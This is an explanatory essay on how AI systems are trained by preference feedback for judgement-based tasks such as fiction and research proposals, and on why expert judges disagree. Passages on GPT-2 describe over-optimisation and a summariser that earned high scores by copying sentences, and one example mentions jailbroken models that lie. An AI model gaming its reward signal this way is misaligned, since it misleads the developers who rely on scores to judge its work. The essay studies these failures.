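# How AI systems learn tasks where success is a matter of degree and experts disagree

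## What judgement-based tasks are and how AI systems are trained on them

A judgement-based task is one whose success a person has to assess because no procedure can check it. For example, a magazine might have to choose between two openings for a short story about a woman who returns to her late father's house. The first is "The kettle was still warm, and her father had been dead for two days." The second is "There were still fourteen stairs." One editor prefers the first because a reader will want to know who has been in the house. Another prefers the second and thinks the kettle is a gimmick. They talk it over and each sees the other's point, but neither changes their mind.

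Developers now train AI systems on many tasks of this kind, from writing fiction and summaries to planning experiments. Training needs some signal of what counts as better, usually a record of which of two pieces a judge preferred. If the editor who liked the kettle supplies the record, it shows only that the editor preferred the kettle to the stairs, and leaves out both the editor's reason and the colleague's disagreement.

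### Degrees, disputes and unstated criteria

Researchers tend to call judgement-based tasks "subjective". *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on scoring machine-written stories, applies the word to writing in general, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies it to judging creative writing. The word covers three properties, and a task can have any one of them without the others.

Graded success means that success comes in degrees, with no line between right and wrong. In the 100 metres, for example, 9.9 seconds is better than 10.1, but no time is the correct one. People agree that a faster time is better, and a clock can measure it, so graded success causes little trouble on its own.

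A standard is disputed when competent judges still disagree about it after careful consideration. This can happen even when the verdict is yes or no and both sides can write down their criteria in full. For example, astronomers disagree about whether Pluto is a planet. Some require a planet to have cleared its orbit of other bodies, while others require only a certain size and roundness, so more observation of Pluto will not end the disagreement.

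Tacit criteria are standards that a judge applies but cannot fully state. Native English speakers agree that "a big red ball" is right and "a red big ball" is wrong, but few can state the rule.

The story openings have all three. The kettle opening may be slightly better than the stairs opening or far better, and the editors disagree about whether it is better at all. The editor who called it a trick would struggle to define "trick" well enough for someone else to recognize another one.

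In practice, it can be hard to tell whether readers disagree because they have different standards or because some of them are poor judges. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published part of a story by a new model, a piece of metafiction (fiction about its own writing), and readers disagreed about whether it was good. The essay *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* takes this disagreement as a sign that readers share no hidden list of criteria, since they want different and often conflicting things from fiction. But the essayist admits to having read little metafiction and disliked most of it, so some of the disagreement may have come from readers who were poor judges of the genre.

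Inconsistency can also look like disagreement. An AI model that compares the same two stories twice may give different answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* collected seven times as many verdicts to average this out, but points out that averaging cannot remove disagreement that comes from real ambiguity about which piece is better.

A computer-checked proof has none of the three properties. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same output file, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The only step that relied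 on human judgement was the experts' check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Deciding whether the proof is elegant, by contrast, is a judgement-based task.

When a task has checkable answers, a program marks each one correct or incorrect, and training makes correct answers more likely. No such program exists for a poem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference by comparing a question that has a right answer, who is president of the United States, with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. For the poems, the closest available substitute for a right answer is which one people prefer.

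### How the training works

The process begins with **pretraining**. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers run the model on an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

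The next stage is **fine-tuning on examples**. Developers write or collect requests paired with good answers, and continue the same next-token training on them. The model now responds to a question with an answer, but it is still imitating. A model trained on example stories learns to write stories like those examples, including the weak examples.

To get beyond imitation, developers collect **preference pairs**, each consisting of two pieces of work and a record of which one a judge preferred. For both people and machines, comparing work is easier than writing it or marking it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked people for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as people got used to the model's changing output. The team switched to asking which of four pieces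 was best. However, a comparison leaves out a good deal of information. Lambert notes that the winner need not be good, only better than the other piece. In some early work at the AI company Anthropic, people used an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred a piece, but the training reduced each mark to a win or loss.

Developers use the pairs to train a **reward model**, which learns from human judgements to score new work. They take a copy of the language model, change its output from next-token probabilities to a single number, and adjust it until the preferred piece in each pair tends to get the higher number. (They usually relate choices to numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses in comparisons into a score for each item.) The reward model can then score pieces that no person has read, which makes the method practical. Ziegler and colleagues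 used 5,000 human choices to train a model on style, and during training it produced two million pieces of text, each of which needed a score.

The last step is **reinforcement learning**, or learning by trial and error. The language model produces many pieces, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring pieces become likelier. Nobody shows the model what it should have written. It gets only a number for what it did write. To stop the model from drifting into strange text, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score *r*:

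R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how large the penalty is for a given difference between them. With β at 0.1, a text that has become a hundred times more likely since the start of training loses about 0.46 points, nearly half a standard deviation on the scale the team used. When the team removed the penalty in a test with an automatic score for cheerfulness, the model produced runs such as "easily easily easily". This is an extreme case of over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a rising score still means better work.

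Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a common shortcut called direct preference optimisation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) uses OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, direct preference optimisation, and a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last two stages train the same model first on preferences and then on right answers.

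### Cheaper substitutes for human verdicts

People are slow and expensive judges. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a verdict from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore rely heavily on AI judges. An AI judge is any model used to assess work, whether a trained reward model or a general language model asked which story is better. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories, using a much larger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert. The larger model described a story's merits at length and then scored it. When it scored the same story repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

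A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring work, makes the judge's job more definite. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method in which an AI judge scores each piece of work against the rubric, and the result becomes a single number that replaces a program's yes or no. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion is that the response contains exactly five artefacts, which a program could almost check by counting. Another is that the language is engaging and stimulates curiosity. Assessing this is itself a smaller judgement-based task, and the same AI judge does it.

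AI judges cost far less than human graders. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run in which an AI judge graded eight responses to each of 32 prompts at each of 50 steps, a total of 12,800 responses, for about $12. Human grading at a dollar per response would have cost about a thousand times as much. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but it still failed some of the criteria for content and facts.

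The drawback of cheap AI verdicts is bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human verdicts are noisy but have little bias, while the reverse is true of AI verdicts. People's errors vary in direction, so more data helps to cancel them out. An AI judge tends to make the same error every time, so training steadily pushes the model towards that error.

### Measuring agreement

To find out whether an AI judge can stand in for a person, or whether people share a standard in the first place, researchers count how often two judges agree. The agreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which two judges choose the same piece. Say that the two editors read 100 pairs of openings and agree on 70. That sounds respectable until one remembers that two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Kappa is a measure of agreement corrected for chance. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most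 that there could have been:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when comparing tasks with different numbers of options. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers chose one option out of four, so chance agreement was 25%. When asked which continuation of a passage was the most cheerful, two labellers agreed 38% of the time, a kappa of 0.17. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time, a kappa of 0.49. The researchers had designed the task and were trying to do it well, yet their agreement was only about halfway between chance and full agreement.

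### Likely text and liked text

In 2017, researchers used human comparisons to train agents to play Atari video games. In 2019 they applied the method to the style of text, because pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, which is not always what people prefer. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of experiments from that winter, explains that a model trained to predict a collection of poems has to predict the bad ones as well as the good, so its own output is about average for the collection. The model also picks one word at a time, and its text can wander or become repetitive even when each sentence is flawless. Since nobody can write a rule for good poetry or will rate millions of snippets by hand, researchers trained one network to imitate critics and used it to grade another network's output.

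In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used human preferences to train GPT-2, a language model from that year. Labellers read a short excerpt from a book with four continuations, each about a sentence long, and picked the most "positive and happy" or, in a separate run, the most "vividly descriptive". They had written instructions and also learned from some fifty examples that the researchers had labelled. The team acknowledged that the instructions did not completely define the task, so even these criteria were partly tacit. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The cheerful model also beat one trained on an automatic detector of positive reviews in 77% of cases, so the human choices contained information that the detector missed.

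Training worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time, but the researchers thought the labellers were wrong. OpenAI attributed this preference to labellers wanting to work quickly, since copied sentences are quick to verify. The agreement figures loosely fit this explanation, because people who share a shortcut can agree with one another. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers agreed with one another 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38%.

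The experimenter who tried the method on poems and folk tunes got disappointing results. After about 7,400 ratings, the trained model's output won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. The most likely cause seemed to be a lack of ratings. The method did work with more data and larger models, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, made it standard.

The copied summaries had earned high scores and were not what anyone at OpenAI wanted. Why do judgement-based tasks resist optimisation in this way, when training against a proof checker does not? Careless labellers are only part of the answer, since AI judges, which are never in a hurry, go wrong as well. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers had leading models compare sections of academic papers by human experts with machine-written versions, and the models picked the machine's text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. (This counts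 as a failure only if the experts' text was better, which the researchers assumed.)

Feedback may also be limited in what it can convey. The editor who preferred the stairs noticed a reaction to the kettle, distrusted the line because of it, and could partly explain why. The preference pair records only the editor's choice. A model trained on enough of these choices might recover the judgement behind them, or it might learn only their pattern. In that case, judging well might require something like the editor's awareness of their own reaction, which is self-awareness in some sense of the term.

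## Why expert judges disagree

When two editors choose different openings, the record shows that they disagreed but not why. Expert disagreement has four main causes, and the cause determines what anyone can do about it.

A slip is a mistake the judge would correct as soon as someone pointed it out. An editor skimming a pile of submissions might miss the words "for two days" and see nothing odd about a warm kettle. A second reading or a colleague's comment corrects the slip. Collecting more verdicts also works if different judges err in different directions.

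Instability means that one judge's verdict changes from one day to another without any new reason. An editor choosing between two passages might pick one on Monday and the other on Friday. Averaging several verdicts from the same editor reduces the instability. Discussion may not help, because an editor can sincerely defend Monday's choice and still reverse it on Friday.

Editors may also have different information or make different predictions. One may remember that a rival magazine ran a story about a warm kettle last spring, or may expect subscribers to be tired of mysteries. Editors can share the fact about the rival in discussion, and an experienced editor is more likely to know it already. They will find it harder to settle the prediction before the issue comes out. Collecting more verdicts does not help if every editor lacks the same fact.

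Finally, the editors may have different standards. Even if they know the same facts and expect the same response from readers, they may disagree because one values curiosity and the other values restraint. Discussion sometimes changes one editor's mind, but often it only makes the difference clear. Polling a thousand more editors would show how many hold each view, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement. More expertise might not settle it either, since both editors are already experts. Their employer could tell them both to reward restraint, but they would then agree because they were following an instruction.

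### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, studied why judges of student writing disagree. They gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 distinguished readers: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers used nine grades, and the researchers did not try to align the readers' standards.

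Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. These counts overstate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a single eccentric reader can add a grade that no one else gave. A better guide is the correlation between readers, which measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

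The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that here picks out groups of readers whose grades follow a similar pattern. They found a substantial core of agreement about the general merit of the papers, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences between readers. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. A reader who cares most about ideas will grade an original essay full of spelling mistakes higher than a reader who cares most about mechanics will, and the two would differ in the same way on the next such essay.

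In an earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. They too found considerable general agreement, along with three faint schools of thought that they could not distinguish from chance. The 1961 study had many more essays and readers, so its five schools are less likely to be due to chance.

Specialists in writing assessment, including Haswell, later criticised the 1961 study for reducing readers' responses to five factors. Haswell has since defended the study's purpose, arguing that Diederich wanted to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences and that others turned the factors into a way of marking papers as pass or fail.

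The schools of thought explain only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variability in grades was either random or peculiar to individual readers, and the study reports these two together. They call for different responses, because a second reading might correct a harsh grade that was random, but a reader with a lasting private preference would give the same grade again.

### Asking the same person twice

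Psychologists who study taste separate the two by having people repeat their judgements. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women to rate how much they liked 100 abstract paintings and how attractive they found 100 men's faces, on a seven-point scale. The women rated everything again a week later.

Suppose that almost everyone likes painting A more than painting B. That is shared taste. If Anna prefers A in both weeks and Berta prefers B in both weeks, the difference between them is private taste. If Anna changes her mind between the weeks, that is instability. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from shared taste (S) and how much from private taste (P), and calculated

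private share = P / (P + S)

For paintings, P was 1.34 and S was 0.46, so private taste made up 74% of taste. For faces it made up only 36%. Instability and other unexplained variation accounted for a further 23% of all the variation in ratings of paintings, and 18% for faces. (Some women also gave higher ratings than others across the board, which the formula leaves out.)

The repeated ratings also suggest that disagreement about the paintings was not just noise. The correlation between a woman's first and second sets of ratings was 0.71 on average, while the correlation between two different women's ratings was about 0.2. If the disagreement had been just noise, a woman's two sets would have been no more alike than two different women's. Some of the women may have remembered their earlier ratings, which would inflate the first figure, but with 200 images, memory is unlikely to explain the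 whole gap.

The researchers asked roughly half the women to ignore their own taste and rate what other people would like. The share of private taste in the ratings of paintings fell only from 74% to 68%, so even when the women tried to judge abstract art by a common standard, they mostly used different ones.

These women were not art experts, and abstract painting is probably an extreme case. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* reports that in an earlier experiment, where Vessel and Rubin had people choose between pairs of images, individuals were consistent and agreed with one another much more about real-world images than about abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin's explanation was that people share associations with real scenes, while an abstract image means something different to each viewer.

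Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, found high agreement about faces and natural landscapes, and more individual variation for paintings and architecture. People were about equally consistent with themselves across these domains, so being less sure of their own preferences does not explain the lower agreement about art. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), where Vessel worked, suggested that art and architecture have no clear relevance to most people's lives, which may keep people's tastes in them from converging.

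### Two committees for the same paper

Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, showed that reviewers of scientific papers often disagree, even though they share much of their training and have to give reasons for their judgments.

In 2014 the conference's programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

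The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.35. Again, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

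To find out how much of this came from individual reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score for a paper into three parts:

score = common quality + reviewer's generosity + reviewer's particular opinion

After they removed differences in reviewers' generosity, common quality explained about half of the remaining variation in scores, and individual opinion, which they called "subjective", explained the other half. But each reviewer scored each paper only once, so the model could not separate lasting standards from slips, passing moods or gaps in knowledge. Leder and colleagues' method would have counted part of the subjective half as instability.

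The 2021 chairs asked senior committee members to read the other committee's reviews, and received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes were about the value of a contribution or the seriousness of a limitation. In others, one committee had found a problem the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, and another reader can resolve that kind of disagreement.

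Some papers are borderline because quality is a matter of degree. Two committees may have almost the same opinion of a paper, but if one is slightly more enthusiastic, it may accept the paper while the other rejects it. When the chairs counted decisions on papers that could easily have gone either way as consistent, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. Preference pairs have the same problem, since two editors who think a pair of openings almost equally good still have to pick one, and they may choose differently.

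One might expect experts to agree most readily on the very best work. At NeurIPS they did not. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. (The chairs suggest that choosing highlights may be more subjective than scoring a paper, since it also depends on what will interest a broad audience.)

In a related survey, even co-authors ranking their joint papers by scientific contribution disagreed about a third of the time. They knew the papers well, so misreading probably doesn't explain the disagreement. They may have applied different standards, had different expectations about a paper's influence, or favoured the papers they had worked on most.

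More agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers according to the length of their reference lists would agree with each other and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 papers' review scores with their citation counts. The scores correlated significantly with citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers could recognise poor papers but not good ones. That may be too harsh, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

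### Recording experts as they argue

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to showing why experts disagree by recording their discussions. Anthropic published TASTE in August 2026 as a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI models judge research proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research concerns risks from future systems, so nobody can check in advance which proposal is best.

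The team started from 93 proposals by human researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired them, and then wrote new proposals. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals for each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals.

Four researchers worked on each question. Each first scored the three proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners, and revised their scores separately. To measure agreement, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Comparing partners' preferences would have exaggerated agreement, since they had just talked.

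| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. The team's main result is a rise to 68%, but that required both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone left agreement at chance, and the filter alone raised it to 59%. Together they raised kappa from 0.06 to 0.36, about the level of the NeurIPS committees. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points.

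Discussion may have helped by giving researchers better grounds for their confidence. A researcher who learns that they misread a proposal can correct the score or stop claiming to be sure of it. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each strongly confident researcher's original scores with their partner's, without discussion. Agreement was 57%, no better than before, so the conversations seem to have helped in a way that averaging did not.

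An AI model sorted the 129 disagreements in the recordings by main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6%, both had found the text confusing. In 9%, one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work. The largest group, 23%, came from different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Another 5% concerned how far a proposal had to answer the question, and the remaining 19% had other causes. The list does not include instability in a researcher's own scores, which recordings could hardly reveal because people can give reasons for a score even if they would have given a different one a day earlier.

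A single disagreement can have several of these causes. Two researchers discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get an AI model to break its rules, leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step and had not seen earlier papers on the subject. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After sharing what they knew, they still weighed novelty differently. The first researcher now scored the two proposals equally but still ranked the original favourite first.

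### What the TASTE filter removes

For the benchmark, the team kept only choices in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, because one appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs. That left 92 pairs, many of which combined proposals written for different questions.

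The estimated agreement on these pairs is 77% (kappa 0.54). Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and compared the two. They found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that allowed a more direct comparison. Without the four proposals that appeared most often, agreement was about 70%.

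The filter removed disagreements without resolving them. A large gap in scores usually means an easy choice, so the benchmark now mostly tests the ability to tell clearly better proposals from clearly worse ones. Only 50 of the 135 proposals remain, and only two of those have the top score of 5. A research director choosing between two excellent proposals faces a different task, and the NeurIPS committees agreed least about the top submissions.

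The filter also gives some people more influence than others. Ten researchers took part, but only six gave answers that passed the filter, and one of them supplied 38 of the benchmark's 92 preferred answers. Confidence may reflect knowledge of a topic, but it also reflects temperament, so a test like this one can leave out a cautious expert's standards. Requiring other researchers to agree guards against one person's eccentricity, but not against a preference the whole group shares.

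The filter is still useful. If experts agree on only 53% of pairs, even a model with excellent judgement would score close to chance, and we would learn little about it from the test. But a high score on the filtered pairs shows only that a model matches experts where they are sure, not how it would choose where they are divided.

### How the models did

Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best model on TASTE, scoring 60% at its highest reasoning setting and 48% when set to reason briefly. The other models scored between 41% and 59%, and the team could not distinguish any of them from chance. The researchers' 77% is not quite comparable, because each researcher had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not.

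Some of the models' errors resembled slips. Reversing the order of two proposals moved some models' estimates of which was better by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although their instructions were to judge its content. With the question visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

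The models also seemed to have different standards from the researchers. The team asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but hardly correlated with most of the models' own preferences. So the models could recognise the kind of novelty that researchers liked, but gave it little weight when choosing between proposals.

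Examples of the researchers' earlier judgements helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

### Is disagreement noise or legitimate difference?

Developers often treat disagreement in training data as noise. They take the majority verdict and discard the rest, or leave out pairs that judges disagree on, as the original release of the HelpSteer2 training dataset did with its most disputed examples. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recovered the individual verdicts and argued that most of the disagreement had sensible causes.

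The researchers studied two datasets of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses, unless all of the verdicts were ties or slight preferences. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

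The researchers then examined samples of the diverging pairs and identified ten causes in four classes. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
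| Refusal | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Refusing as beyond the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Error | Mistakes or faulty output | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses invented suitable words, and choosing between them was a matter of taste. In another, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53.

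Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preference and only a minority from error. This is evidence against the claim that disagreement is noise, and the studies of taste are stronger evidence against it. Random variation should not recur when the same person judges again, but participants in Leder and colleagues' research matched their own earlier preferences far more closely than anyone else's. The essay readers' disagreements also formed patterns, which random errors would not.

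But some disagreement comes from judges' mistakes rather than from legitimate differences in their standards. Some of the NeurIPS reviewers missed incorrect proofs, and the TASTE researchers misread proposals in 17% of the recorded disagreements. Even with the chatbot responses, errors played a part in 14% to 24% of the pairs that judges disagreed about.

The share of disagreements that Zhang and colleagues attribute to preference may also be too high. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a difference in length may not have caused the disagreement. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Some of the causes they list are closer to missing information than to different standards. One user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a server's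 command prompt. Annotators had to guess which the user wanted, and asking the user would have settled it.

A stable preference isn't necessarily a good one. An annotator who always picks the longer response is consistent, whether they value detail or just want to finish quickly. Telling these motives apart requires evidence beyond the choice itself, such as the annotator's reasons or their verdict on a long response with a serious mistake.

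Ordinary training mostly ignores disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on the two datasets and found that the models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's verdict instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. The researchers then built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, to reflect how much opinions of it vary. It was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

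## Turning many judges' comparisons into one score

Suppose two editors mark the story openings out of ten. A generous editor gives the kettle 8 and the stairs 6, and a harsher one gives them 5 and 3. Both put the kettle two points ahead. But if the harsh editor had read only the kettle and the generous one only the stairs, the stairs would have scored higher, 6 to 5, even though both editors prefer the kettle. Comparisons avoid this problem because every editor, harsh or generous, has to pick one of the two. They also avoid the drifting scale that led Ziegler and colleagues to stop using marks out of ten.

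A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was, so developers estimate this from the share of judges who picked it. If nearly every judge did, they infer that the winner is far better, and if barely more than half did, only slightly better. This inference can fail when judges have different standards.

### From wins to scores

Psychologists have been making this inference for about a century. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares specimens of handwriting. The observer's reaction to the same specimen varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer prefers whichever specimen produces the stronger reaction at that moment. The worse specimen will often win by luck if the two are almost equally good, but rarely if they are far apart, so the share of wins indicates the size of the gap.

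This works only if we know how much the reactions vary. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example in which specimen B beats A in 71% of judgements and C beats B in 71%, although one gap in quality is two-thirds the size of the other. The percentages are equal because reactions to some specimens vary more, which makes the larger gap harder to notice.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes the same amount of variation for every item. If X has the score s(X) and Y has the score s(Y), then

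P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y)))

When two items have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred in a comparison. An item that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

A reward model has to produce these scores from the text alone. For each preference pair, the training program calculates a loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse:

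loss = ln(1 + e^−(s(winner) − s(loser)))

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives both pieces the same score, 0.13 if it scores the winner 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points lower. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over all the pairs.

### One record, two possible groups of judges

If the kettle beats the stairs in 60% of comparisons, the total loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60%, which requires a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A gap of 2 would fit the kettle's wins better but its defeats so much worse that the average loss would rise from 0.67 to 0.93.

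Two very different groups of judges could have produced this record. In one group, every judge finds the openings close and picks the kettle 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of the judges always pick the kettle and 40% always pick the stairs. The agreement rate doesn't help to tell them apart. Two different judges agree if both pick the kettle or both pick the stairs, and in either group the chance of that is

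0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Telling the groups apart requires asking the same judges again. Judges in the first group will repeat their verdict 52% of the time, while those in the second will repeat it every time. The difference matters when choosing an opening, because hardly anybody in the first group would mind either one, but any choice disappoints at least 40% of readers in the second.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs that no number of judges giving one comparison each can distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under some further assumptions, two comparisons from each judge are enough. Asking judges for the best of three responses can also work, and the time they take to answer may show how strongly they feel. *Direct Preference Optimization with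 Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that preferences among three responses are necessary when developers don't know how their judges differ. All of these methods collect more information from each person, which can't be recovered from a dataset of single, anonymous verdicts.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

Now suppose readers compare three endings for the story. In ending A, the last sentence breaks off halfway. In B, the woman locks up the house and drives home. In C, she wakes up and finds that she dreamt the whole visit. Every reader is consistent, but 60% of them rank the endings A, B, C, while the other 40% can't stand the broken sentence and rank them B, C, A.

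| Ending | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But if developers sample all three pairs equally often and fit the Bradley–Terry model, B gets the highest score. With A's score set at 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's is about −1.24. According to these scores, B should beat A 58% of the time, but it actually loses to A 60% of the time.

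This happens because one score per ending can't reproduce all three results at once. At the lowest possible loss, the model still gets each ending's average win rate right. For example, it predicts that A will win 42% of the time against B and 78% against C. Both figures are wrong, but they average to the correct 60%. An ending with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the endings by average win rate, with B first.

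If the developers drop C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A leads by 0.41, even though no reader has changed their mind.

Ranking by average win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. A hundred of these readers would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40.

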